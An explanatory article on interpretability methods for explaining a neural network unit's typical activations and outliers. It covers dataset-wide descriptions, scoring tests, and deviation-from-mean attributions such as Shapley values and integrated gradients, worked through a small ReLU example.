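# Explaining a neural network unit's typical activations and its outliers: the deviation-from-mean approach

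## What it means to explain an activation

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a very large number of small calculations. Training sets those calculations by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. The people who trained the network can usually read every weight and still not know how it reaches a given answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out. Many of them pick a single number that the network computes, record its value across many inputs and try to work out what it tracks.

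A unit's activation sometimes falls far from its usual values. These outliers get special attention because a rare, large value may indicate something specific in the input, or an error. One common way to explain an activation is to divide the difference between it and the unit's average activation among the unit's inputs. Researchers disagree about whether this method explains outliers, even though it seems well suited to them. Part of the disagreement is over what an explanation should provide.

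### Units and activations

A neuron is the simplest part of a network to study. It multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products (often with a constant) and applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives the example of a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 that receives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The products add up to 0.666, which is positive, so the neuron outputs 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its total for the same inputs is about −3.02, so it outputs zero.

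Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define a unit as "any scalar function of network inputs", where a scalar is a single number. A unit can be a neuron, a channel of an image network (a pattern detector applied at every position in the picture), a direction in activation space (a weighted mix of many neurons) or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to break a layer's activity into parts people can interpret). A unit's activation is its value on one input. A channel produces a map of values, so one first has to reduce the map to a single number, such as its largest entry.

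### A unit small enough to check by hand

Take a unit with three independent inputs, a, b and c. It computes z = 2a + b − c − 1 and outputs h, which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Input a is 4 on 5% of examples and 0 on the rest, b is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, and c is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

We can only say what is usual for this unit relative to a reference dataset D, the inputs on which we measure its activations. Here D has only eight kinds of input.

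| a | b | c | Share of D | z | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 23.75% | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 23.75% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 23.75% | −1.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 23.75% | −0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.25% | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.25% | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.25% | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The mean of a quantity over D, written E[ ], is its average with each kind of input weighted by its share of D. The means of a, b and c are 0.2, 1 and 0.5. Since z is a weighted sum plus a constant, its mean follows from theirs: E[z] = 2 × 0.2 + 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.1. The mean of h can't be calculated from these means because the unit sets negative values of z to zero, so we need the table. The four rows with a = 0 have an average output of 0.05 and the four with a = 4 an average of 7.5, so E[h] = 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 7.5 = 0.4225. Feeding the unit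 the average value of each input gives z = −0.1 and an output of 0, which differs from its average output of 0.4225.

Variance measures how widely values spread. It is their average squared distance from the mean, and it can be computed as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. For h, this is 2.8365 − 0.4225², or about 2.66. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 1.63, and is on the same scale as h.

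Now let x* = (4, 1.2, 0) be the input whose activation needs explaining. The unit outputs 8.2. Its deviation, the activation minus the mean, is 8.2 − 0.4225 = 7.7775, or 7.78 after rounding, which is about 4.8 standard deviations. No fixed cut-off separates outliers from the rest, but 4.8 standard deviations would pass most of them. All three inputs have the value that pushes the output up most: a and b are at their highest and c at its lowest. Nothing in the arithmetic so far shares out the 7.78 among them. (The mean is also an odd landmark here, as the unit never outputs 0.4225 and mostly outputs 0.)

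### What counts as an outlier

An outlier is an input on which a unit's activation lies far from the values it usually takes on D, so a different D can change which inputs are outliers. If D held only inputs with a = 4, the mean of h would be 7.5 and its standard deviation about 0.54, and the activation on x* would be only 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is not unusual. The size of the entries in D also matters. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, evaluations of unit explanations may record one activation per whole input, per token (a word or piece of a word), or per pixel, and each choice gives its own mean and spread.

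The definition concerns the activation, and the input itself may look ordinary. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an informal research statement from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), distinguishes inputs that look odd in themselves from inputs that the function handles oddly, where neither property implies the other. In the small unit, every value in x* is common enough in D, with even a = 4 appearing in one in twenty inputs, but the output is extreme. The input (0, 9, 8) resembles nothing in D, and the unit outputs 0 on it, as it does on most inputs.

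An activation is an outlier if it is unusual for its own unit, which is easy to confuse with being large compared with other units. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, ran Meta's language model LLaMA2-7B on 100 long texts and found one position in its internal state with a mean of 2,556.8 and a standard deviation of 141.0. The median size of the values around it was about 0.2. A value of 2,600 at that position is only about a third of a standard deviation above the mean, so it needs no special explanation. At the position they chose to represent the median, where the mean was 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.3, a value of 2 would be six standard deviations above the mean.

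They then overwrote the extreme values, at most four in any text, to see what depended on them. Setting them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on a group of question-answering tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their means left it at 68.94%. At least on those tests, the network evidently depends heavily on the constant part and hardly at all on the variation around it, so a method that explains deviations from the mean would have almost nothing to explain. Why the mean is so large is a separate question. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces such activations to one particular layer in each model it examines, and finds that in Qwen3-4B the state carrying them keeps nearly the same size and direction across inputs.

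The term "outlier" can be confusing because some papers on language models use "outlier features" to mean dimensions that are large on most texts, a label that compares a unit with its neighbours. For x*, the relevant comparison is with the same unit's activations on other inputs.

### Two questions about one unit

A global explanation of the small unit describes what it responds to in general, across D. Feucht and Bau give the usual form of this question as "what input causes this neuron to fire most strongly?" A local explanation describes why the unit output 8.2 on x*. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) makes the same distinction between explanations of a model or a neuron and explanations of individual input samples.

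"It responds to a" is a fair global answer for the small unit, because the four inputs with a = 4 produce all of its large outputs. But it doesn't help explain why the unit outputs 0.2 on the input (0, 1.2, 0), where a is 0. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) counts a neuron as having fired whenever its activation is positive. By that definition the small unit fires on 28.75% of inputs, and a is 0 in more than four out of five of those firings.

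Those firings are weak, and one could probably ignore them for this unit, but it is less clear that one can ignore weak firings in real networks. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) report in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that very different inputs often produce its lower activations.

A correct description of a neuron can leave even its strong activations unexplained. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that fires strongly for both hairy dogs and mazes. For each of the 100 images that activate a neuron most, the method computes how much every neuron in the layer below contributed, then groups the images by those contributions. The dogs and mazes fall into separate groups because different lower-level neurons drive the activation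 in each case. "Dogs or mazes" therefore describes the neuron correctly but doesn't identify which lower-level neurons activated it on a particular image.

In language models, the cause of an activation may also lie some distance from the token where the unit fires. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, collected the 20 passages that activated each neuron most strongly, and traced the activations back to the tokens of each passage. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. Describing a neuron in a later layer by the words on which it peaks would therefore miss much of what caused the peak.

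Explaining one activation also does not explain the unit as a whole. A person who studied only x* could work out how the output would move if a, b or c changed a little, but not that a is 0 on 95% of inputs, or that b has no effect when a = 0 and c = 1. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the more familiar example of a bank rejecting a loan application, where explaining that one decision does not lead to an understanding of the whole system.

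Global answers are only as general as the dataset behind them. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they were statements of historical events that opened with a date, and in a sample of novels, they described characters pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each pattern would have been a convincing explanation if the researchers had used only one dataset. Across four datasets, they counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

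A complete global account of a unit can still leave open how to explain a single activation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* argues that a complete enough global account would settle every case. Its example is the SIR model of epidemics, a short set of equations that describes a whole outbreak and can be used to simulate any particular course of it. The small unit's equation leaves nothing out and always yields 8.2 on x*, but it does not determine how much of the 7.78 belongs to each of a, b and c.

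Explaining an activation requires a reference point and a rule for dividing the activation among the inputs. In the simplest scheme in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, by Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), an input's contribution is the output's sensitivity to that input multiplied by the difference between the input's value and a reference value. They apply it to a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. For one sample with a low predicted strength, the low cement content and below-average age lower the prediction, and a large amount of blast furnace slag partly offsets this. An input at its reference value has a contribution of zero, however sensitive the output is to it. The explanation therefore depends heavily on the reference point, or baseline, which may be zero, the mean, a value drawn at random from D or another input altogether. The method in Arora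 and colleagues multiplies each input by the output's sensitivity to it, which is equivalent to using a baseline of zero.

The two kinds of explanation can complement each other. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, hold that each gives only "partial insights" and combine them. For example, they examine a channel that responds to animals on branches and show that, for one picture of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, lower-level channels for feathers and horizontal wood activated it. They add that other paths through the network could activate the same channel. The disagreement over which kind of explanation an outlier needs is harder to resolve.

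### Four views of what explains an outlier

On one view, an explanation of a unit is a description that predicts its activations over all of D, and an outlier that the description covers needs no further explanation. On a second view, explaining a single firing means dividing its deviation from the mean among the unit's inputs. On a third, from ARC, an outlier is explained only to the extent that the reasons for the unit's ordinary variation on D also account for the deviation on x*. On a fourth, explaining an outlier means saying what made it improbable or what caused it. Idé and Abe (2023) argue for a version of this view in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, on the grounds that several standard attribution methods are insensitive to the deviation that makes a sample anomalous.

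These views differ on four questions. Is the mean a fair reference for a unit that outputs 0 most of the time? How should one divide a deviation among a unit's inputs when they rise and fall together, as the inputs of real units generally do but a, b and c do not? Do explanations of many single inputs add up to a general account of the unit? And does explaining normal variation help to catch abnormal inputs? *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes work based on the hope that it does, in which researchers try to flag odd behaviour in a language model without knowing in advance what triggers it.

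## The view that a unit is explained by its behaviour over a whole dataset

Global descriptions, such as "it responds to a" for the small unit, are easier to test than explanations of single activations. Whoever explains one activation usually already knows that the unit output 8.2, and it is hard to say what further observation would prove them wrong. A description of the whole unit applies to inputs that its author has never seen, so other people can test it. It also doesn't need redoing for each input, which matters when a network has thousands of units and processes millions of inputs. Oikarinen and Weng need about four seconds of computing time to describe one neuron in an image network.

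The argument also applies to outliers. Someone who knows that the unit outputs about 7.5 whenever a = 4 will not be very surprised by 8.2 on x*, so a supporter of global descriptions could fairly ask what is left to explain.

### From activations to a score

Most work of this kind follows the same steps. Researchers run the network over a dataset and record the unit's activation on every input. They pick a few inputs to explain, usually those with the highest activations. A person, a language model or a program that searches a list of concepts then describes what these inputs have in common. Next, a simulator (again a person or a model) reads the description and predicts the unit's activation on inputs that weren't used to write it. The researchers score the description by comparing the predictions with the real activations.

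Bills and colleagues at OpenAI applied simulation to language models in 2023. As Oikarinen and Weng describe the procedure, GPT-4 wrote a description from the five text excerpts that activated a neuron most, then predicted the neuron's activations on five to ten new excerpts. Oikarinen and Weng argue that one model should write the description and a different one should predict the activations. A model that does both may misuse a word the same way each time, and its description will then score well even though it would mislead a person.

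One common score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. To compute it, researchers standardise the real and predicted activations separately, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then multiply the two values for each input and average the products over the test inputs. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The square of the correlation is the fraction of the variance in the activations that the predictions explain when given the best scale and offset.

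Suppose a simulator reads "it responds to a" and predicts 1 when a = 4 and 0 otherwise. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.996 with the small unit's output, so they explain 99.2% of the variance. With the best scaling, they become 7.5 when a = 4 and 0.05 when a = 0. The score also uses the mean as its reference point, but it measures how well the predictions match the pattern of deviations across D and does not attribute any particular deviation to an input.

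Ablation scoring tests whether predictions of a unit's activation are good enough for the rest of the network to use. Oikarinen and Weng replace the activation with the predicted value on each input and measure how far the network's loss (a measure of how wrong its outputs are) moves from its original value. They divide the total movement by the total from using the mean activation instead, and subtract the ratio from 1. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0.

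### What the highest activations leave out

Several well-known methods explain a unit using only the inputs that activate it most. MILAN, which trains a small network to write descriptions, uses the top 15 images, and CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to phrases, uses the top 100. In 2024 Oikarinen and Weng tested how much of a neuron's influence such a small selection covers. They set each channel of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero in turn while the network classified the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

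They define a neuron's impact on one image as I = ½(ΔAcc − ΔL). ΔAcc is the accuracy on that image with the neuron minus the accuracy without it, as a fraction of the network's total accuracy, and ΔL is the same difference for the loss, as a fraction of the total loss. A positive impact means that the neuron helps. They then rank the images by the neuron's activation and define top impact, TI(β), as the share of the total |I| that comes from the highest-ranked fraction β of images. If |I| were the same for every image, TI(β) would equal β. The averages over all channels were as follows.

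| Images included, from the highest activation down | Share of the neuron's total impact |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.258% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.522% |
| 2% | 10.22% |
| 10% | 31.42% |
| 50% | 77.46% |

The top 15 images have about eight times the average impact per image, but there are so few of them that nearly all the impact comes from other images. The top 10% of images account for 12% of the impact in the first layer and 39% in the last block, so the concentration also depends on depth. The small unit is far more concentrated than these channels, since the 5% of inputs with a = 4 produce 89% of its total output.

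Replacing activations with zero, rather than another value, probably affects these figures. A channel that stays at a high, nearly constant level will show an impact on almost every image when set to zero, as the massive activations in LLaMA2 did. Replacing each activation with the channel's mean would have measured only the effect of variation, and the highest activations would probably have accounted for a larger share of the impact.

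The top-impact result is stronger evidence against top-activation descriptions as accounts of a neuron than as accounts of its outliers, because someone who only wants to understand outliers can reasonably look only at the top images. But a description of what those images have in common may also fit thousands of ordinary ones, and then it does not explain why the top images' activations were unusual.

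### Describing more of the range

Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. The predicted activation on image x is w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …, where P(c|x) is the probability that concept c appears in the image. The formula for channel 136 in ResNet-50's last block begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. To find the weights, they first estimate the probability of every concept in every image, either from the dataset's labels or with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase matches an image. They then fit the neuron's activations with a regression that pushes most weights to zero. Finally, they run a search that adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another concept no longer improves the fit enough. The fit uses all the training images, so ordinary activations affect the explanation too.

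Channel 136 shows why this could matter. Its highest activations come from images of snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dog-like animals. Methods that looked only at its top images missed this second response.

On unseen images, the SigLIP version of these linear explanations reached an average correlation of 0.38 for the last block of ResNet-50, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.09 for MILAN. Across five networks, the SigLIP version's correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.50. A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to about 14% of the variance, so even the best method left most of the variation unexplained. The ablation scores were worse, at 0.073 for linear explanations and at most 0.022 for the others, on a scale where predicting the mean scores 0.

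Linear explanations did better partly because a formula with up to ten concepts can fit more than a single phrase can. In *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), linear explanations restricted to one concept had a correlation of 0.24 on ResNet-50. This was still the highest of the eight methods compared, but only a little above CLIP-Dissect's 0.19.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, explained each part of a unit's activation range separately. They built on an earlier method, which takes the top 0.5% of a unit's activations and searches for a logical formula, such as "street AND NOT car", whose labelled regions overlap those activations best. They instead sorted each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with a clustering algorithm and searched for a formula of three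 concepts in each range. Their main tests used the last layer of ResNet18, a small image classifier, and a dataset of scenes with labelled regions. The original search took more than an hour per unit. A shortcut that rules out poor formulas early cut this to under two minutes, which made five searches per unit practical.

Each formula is scored by its overlap: the area where the concept is present and the activation lies in the chosen range, divided by the area where at least one of these holds. The lowest range scored best, at 0.27 on average, and the highest scored worst, at 0.09. The high score for weak activations was misleading, because their formulas were mostly lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the search returned the same kind of formula for untrained networks. By this test, 93% of the lowest ranges had no specific meaning, compared with 37% of the second-lowest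 and almost none above that. The weakest activations in many units may therefore not represent any concept, and a description that ignores them loses little.

La Rosa and colleagues often found a progression in the middle and upper ranges. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels. The researchers inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, while the earlier study, which looked only at the highest activations, had found 31%. They note that these judgements are subjective. They also found that units without a ReLU, whose activations can be negative, had their meaningless range in the middle, near zero. Such a unit can have outliers at both ends, and a description based on its highest activations would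 cover only one end.

### Checking the scores themselves

A description can score high because the test is too easy. In the small-unit example, "highly active" means a = 4, which gives the unit's largest outputs. Recall is the share of highly active inputs that fit the description, and precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that are highly active.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
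|---|---|---|---|
| a is 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.996 |
| a is 4 or b is 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| a is 4 and b is 1.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |

In many studies, people see the inputs that activate a unit most and judge whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall. The second description in the table would get a perfect score, even though it also fits half of the unit's ordinary inputs.

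In 2025 they turned this into two tests of the scores. In the missing-labels test, they take a correct description, find the inputs it fits, and randomly remove half of those matches, which makes the description too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they add random matches until the number doubles, which makes the description too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. They applied the tests to 18 scoring methods on real neurons from image and language models, and on ideal neurons that match a concept perfectly. A method passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in every test.

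Only five methods passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score (which combines precision and recall), overlap, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall failed because adding false matches never lowered it, and precision failed because removing true matches lowered it for only 46% of real neurons. Most failures involved units that rarely fire. With ideal neurons that fired on over 10% of inputs, every method except recall passed the extra-labels test, but with neurons that fired less often, several scores could barely distinguish a correct description from one that was far too broad. Units with occasional outliers often fire this rarely.

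A sound scoring method can give misleading results if the test inputs are poorly chosen. To save effort, some evaluations of language-model neurons take half of their test inputs from the unit's highest activations and the rest at random. In the extra-labels test, correlation dropped for more than 99% of real neurons with ordinary sampling, but for only 60% with this mixture. The small unit has the same problem. Drawing half the test inputs from those with a = 4 raises the correlation for "a is 4 or b is 1.2" from 0.25 to 0.59. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why a 2023 audit by Huang and colleagues found fairly low F1-scores for descriptions from Bills and colleagues that had earned very high correlations on such a mixture.

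They also compared the scores on neurons whose function was already known, such as those in a classifier's final layer. Ordinary correlation ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones most reliably, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Recall reached 0.67, and correlation on the mixed sample reached 0.66.

Ordinary correlation is expensive to measure with human raters because they have to judge whether the description fits each input, including the thousands on which the unit barely activates. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates a cost of about $600 to evaluate one description of one neuron on 50,000 images. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, points out that even a small rate of human error can ruin the score when a concept is rare. In the final version, raters were wrong about 23%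 of the time. If one image in 100 contains the concept, a rater with that error rate will wrongly mark about 23 of the other 99 as containing it.

The final study dealt with both problems statistically. The researchers used SigLIP to predict which images would contribute most to the correlation, showed those to raters more often, and reduced their weight in the calculation to compensate. They also combined several ratings of each image with SigLIP's estimate, allowing for the raters' error rate. These steps cut the cost by a factor of about 40. The researchers then tested five description methods on 100 neurons from ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer (an image network with a different design), using 180 images per neuron and three raters per image.

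Linear explanations did best, but the highest correlations were only about 0.2, which corresponds to roughly 4% of the variance. Two recent methods that use large language models to write descriptions did no better than simpler ones. The researchers attribute this to the methods' focus on the highest activations, which makes the descriptions too specific, and to their uneven quality. The ranking is less reliable than the finding that scores were low, because SigLIP helped both to produce the winning descriptions and to settle the raters' disagreements.

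A description may score low because it is poor or because no short description fits the unit. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, argue that the usual procedure makes it hard to tell which is the case. This matters for the global view because a better description writer would solve only the first problem.

### Several descriptions for one unit

If a unit responds to unrelated things, a one-sentence description of it will be either vague or incomplete. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) treat the texts that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of groups, each with its own trigger, and aim to write one description per group. They studied neurons from four layers in each of three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B).

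A language model reads each neuron's most activating passages and drafts a broad description that keeps every plausible trigger. The system splits this draft into single conditions and clusters those with similar meanings. For one neuron, this separated a group about causes from one about the use of prepositions. The system then scores a description from each group on held-out text, shows a model the earlier versions and their scores, and asks for a better one. In tests, the gains levelled off after about five rounds.

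The Llama neurons had 4.5 to 5.5 groups on average, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 in the other two models. Rewriting the descriptions raised the scores at every layer by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.33 to 0.39 in layer 10 of the Llama model. The main comparison is between the system with and without the rewriting step, so it shows that feedback improves a description but not whether the grouping does.

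These scores look much better than the 0.2 in *Beyond Top Activations*, but the two aren't comparable because the models, input types and tasks differ. Liu and colleagues start with high-activation passages and use each description's own group as its target. A set of narrow descriptions could do well on that task without predicting the neuron's activation on ordinary text. The grouping is still useful for outliers, because a person can check which of the neuron's triggers is present in x*, which isn't possible with a single description that merges the triggers.

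### What a good description leaves open about x*

The description "it responds to a" predicts 7.5 on x*, but the unit outputs 8.2. The remaining 0.7 comes from b being high and c being low, which the description omits. An omission of this size barely changes a dataset-wide score, and even a much larger one can have little effect. Among 10,000 test inputs, a single activation 4.8 standard deviations from the mean accounts for only about 0.2% of the variance, so a description could miss that outlier completely and still score close to 1.

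An explanation can also predict a unit's activations without identifying their cause. Suppose each example in D had a fourth quantity d, equal to 1 whenever a = 4 and to 0 otherwise, and the unit did not receive d. The explanation "It responds to d" would also have a correlation of 0.996. Testing on new inputs from the same source would not help, because a and d would still occur together. La Rosa and colleagues give a more natural example, in which it may be impossible to tell from the pictures that activate a neuron whether it recognises planes or planes in the sky. To find out, one would have to change the sky without changing the plane, or examine how the neuron's activation is calculated.

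A linear explanation divides the predicted activation on a given picture among concepts, each of which adds a definite amount. But channel 136's inputs are the activations of channels in the layer below, not concepts such as "snowmobile", and the formula doesn't show how much each channel contributed. Finding that out requires splitting the deviation among the unit's actual inputs.

The description can also fail completely on an input unlike anything in D. On (0, 9, 0), the small unit computes z = 9 − 1 and outputs 8, nearly as much as on x*. "It responds to a" predicts almost no output there, since a is 0. Testing on held-out inputs from D would not have exposed the error, because no input in D has b above 1.2, and within D a change in b moves the output by at most 0.4. Reading the unit's weights would have shown that b can drive the output by itself, but a description learned from activations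 can include this only if D contains inputs with a large b.

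## The view that one firing is explained by splitting its deviation from the mean

On x*, input a is 4 and its average is 0.2, b is slightly above its average, and c is 0 although its average is 0.5. People who explain single activations calculate how far each of these differences moved the output from its usual value, so that the contributions add up to the output's total deviation. They explain the outlier by the inputs with the largest contributions. Unlike a description learned from activations, this calculation uses the unit's weights.

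### Splitting a weighted sum

The calculation is simplest for z, the total before the ReLU. The mean of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the means, so subtracting E[z] cancels the constant −1 and leaves one term per input:

z(x*) − E[z] = 2 × (4 − 0.2) + 1 × (1.2 − 1) − 1 × (0 − 0.5) = 7.6 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 8.3

In general, the contribution of input i to a weighted sum is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), its weight times its distance from its own mean.

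Input a accounts for 7.6 of the 8.3. Input b adds 1.2 to z on x*, but it adds 1 on average, so its contribution is only 0.2. Input c adds nothing to z on x*, but it subtracts 0.5 on average, so its contribution is +0.5. Anyone who looked only at the inputs present in x* would overlook c. Contributions can also be negative, as on another outlier, (4, 0.8, 1), where the split is 7.6 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 6.9.

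An input's contribution measured from the mean also does not depend on how people code the input. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a linear model with a variable for sex. Measured from an all-zeros baseline, being male contributes 0 under one coding and −10 under the other. Similarly, if we replace c with c′ = 1 − c in the small unit, it becomes z = 2a + b + c′ − 2 and computes the same output as before. Measured from zero, this input's contribution on x* changes from 0 to 1, but measured from the mean, it is 0.5 under both codings.

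Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, state this rule for linear models with independent inputs and credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with noticing it earlier. As printed, their sum starts from the model's constant term, which is −1 here, but the contributions add up to z only if the sum starts from the mean of z, −0.1.

### Two averages for one unit

The ReLU complicates this because the unit's average output (0.4225) and its output on the average input (0) are both called the "mean baseline". They give x* deviations of 7.78 and 8.2, respectively, while the deviation for z is 8.3.

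The gap arises because averaging and the ReLU don't commute. Averaging the inputs first dilutes the rare a = 4 to 0.2, which leaves z just below zero, so the ReLU outputs zero. Averaging the outputs keeps the large values that occur on 5% of examples. For x* the two deviations are only about 5% apart, but for an ordinary input they can have opposite signs. The unit outputs 0.2 on (0, 1.2, 0), which is 0.22 below its average output and 0.2 above its output on the average input. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether we have to explain what lowered the activation or what raised it.

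*The Explanation Game* (2019) accepts either kind of reference. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that one method can produce both, since the contributions add up to the output minus the output at the baseline when there is a single baseline, and to the output minus the average baseline output when there are many random baselines. Lundberg and Lee start from the average output and replace it with the output at the average input only as an approximation, which assumes the model is linear. For z, the replacement introduces no error because both values are −0.1.

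### Averaging over every order

Dividing the 7.78 is harder than dividing the 8.3 because the effect of one input on h now depends on the others. When a is 0, the ReLU removes most of the effect of b and c. Shapley values handle this by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could take effect. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a group's joint earnings among its players.

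The method starts with no input fixed, so the expected output is E[h] = 0.4225. It then sets the inputs to their values in x* one at a time, drawing the others independently from D, and credits each input with the change it makes. In the order b, c, a, which is one of six possible orders, setting b to 1.2 raises the expected output to 0.48, setting c to 0 raises it to 0.60, and setting a to 4 raises it to 8.2.

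| Order | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 7.0775 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| a, c, b | 7.0775 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| b, a, c | 7.22 | 0.0575 | 0.5 |
| b, c, a | 7.6 | 0.0575 | 0.12 |
| c, a, b | 7.505 | 0.2 | 0.0725 |
| c, b, a | 7.6 | 0.105 | 0.0725 |
| **Average** | **7.35** | **0.14** | **0.29** |

Every row adds up to 7.7775, so the averages do too. Input c adds 0.5 when it comes after a and less than 0.13 when it comes before, so its average is less than its 0.5 share of z.

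The usual formula groups orders that have the same inputs before i:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that excludes i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the expected output with the inputs in S fixed. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

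Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list four properties of this rule: the parts add up to the whole; interchangeable inputs get equal parts; an input that never changes v gets nothing; and if one v is a weighted sum of two others, its parts are the same weighted sum of theirs. Shapley proved that no other rule has all four. His proof assumes v is already defined, but defining it requires deciding what it means for an input to be "not fixed". Drawing the missing inputs independently suits a, b and c, which are independent, but the decision matters much more when inputs rise and fall together.

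Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because a unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ sets of inputs to evaluate. Sarpong and Commey regard exact computation as generally infeasible for more than about 20 inputs. Practical versions sample some of the input orders at random.

### Splits based on gradients

Another family of methods uses gradients and takes less compute. The gradient of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes slightly. The gradients of h at x* are the weights, 2, 1 and −1. In the table, r is the baseline input and x is the input to explain.

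| Method | Contribution of input i | What the contributions add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference | gradient at x × (xᵢ − rᵢ) | h(x) − h(r) if h is linear between r and x; otherwise nothing in particular |
| Integrated gradients | average gradient on the straight line from r to x × (xᵢ − rᵢ) | h(x) − h(r) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | weight × (change in h ÷ change in z) × (xᵢ − rᵢ), for a single ReLU unit | h(x) − h(r) |

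Gradient times difference is the simplest of the three. On x* with the mean input as baseline, it again gives 7.6, 0.2 and 0.5, which add up to the deviation of z and exceed h's 8.2. It can fail badly where a function has flattened out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 changed the output by 1.

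Integrated gradients, which they propose as the remedy, is the integral

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂h/∂xᵢ ( r + t(x − r) ) dt

For the small unit, the input moves from the mean input to x* as t goes from 0 to 1, and z rises steadily from −0.1 to 8.2. The ReLU is off until z reaches zero, so the gradients are zero for the first 0.1/8.3, or 1.2%, of the path. After that they equal the weights, so each average gradient is 98.8% of the corresponding weight. The contributions are 7.51 for a, 0.20 for b and 0.49 for c, which add up to 8.2.

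*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduces DeepLIFT, which replaces the gradient of the ReLU with the change in its output divided by the change in its input. Here that ratio is 8.2/8.3, again 98.8%, so the result is identical. The two methods agree exactly on one ReLU unit but can differ in deeper networks. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) reports that their results were highly correlated in most tests, but not where a network multiplies activations together, as the gates in some language models do. In such networks, the contributions computed by the tested form of DeepLIFT may not even sum to the total change in output.

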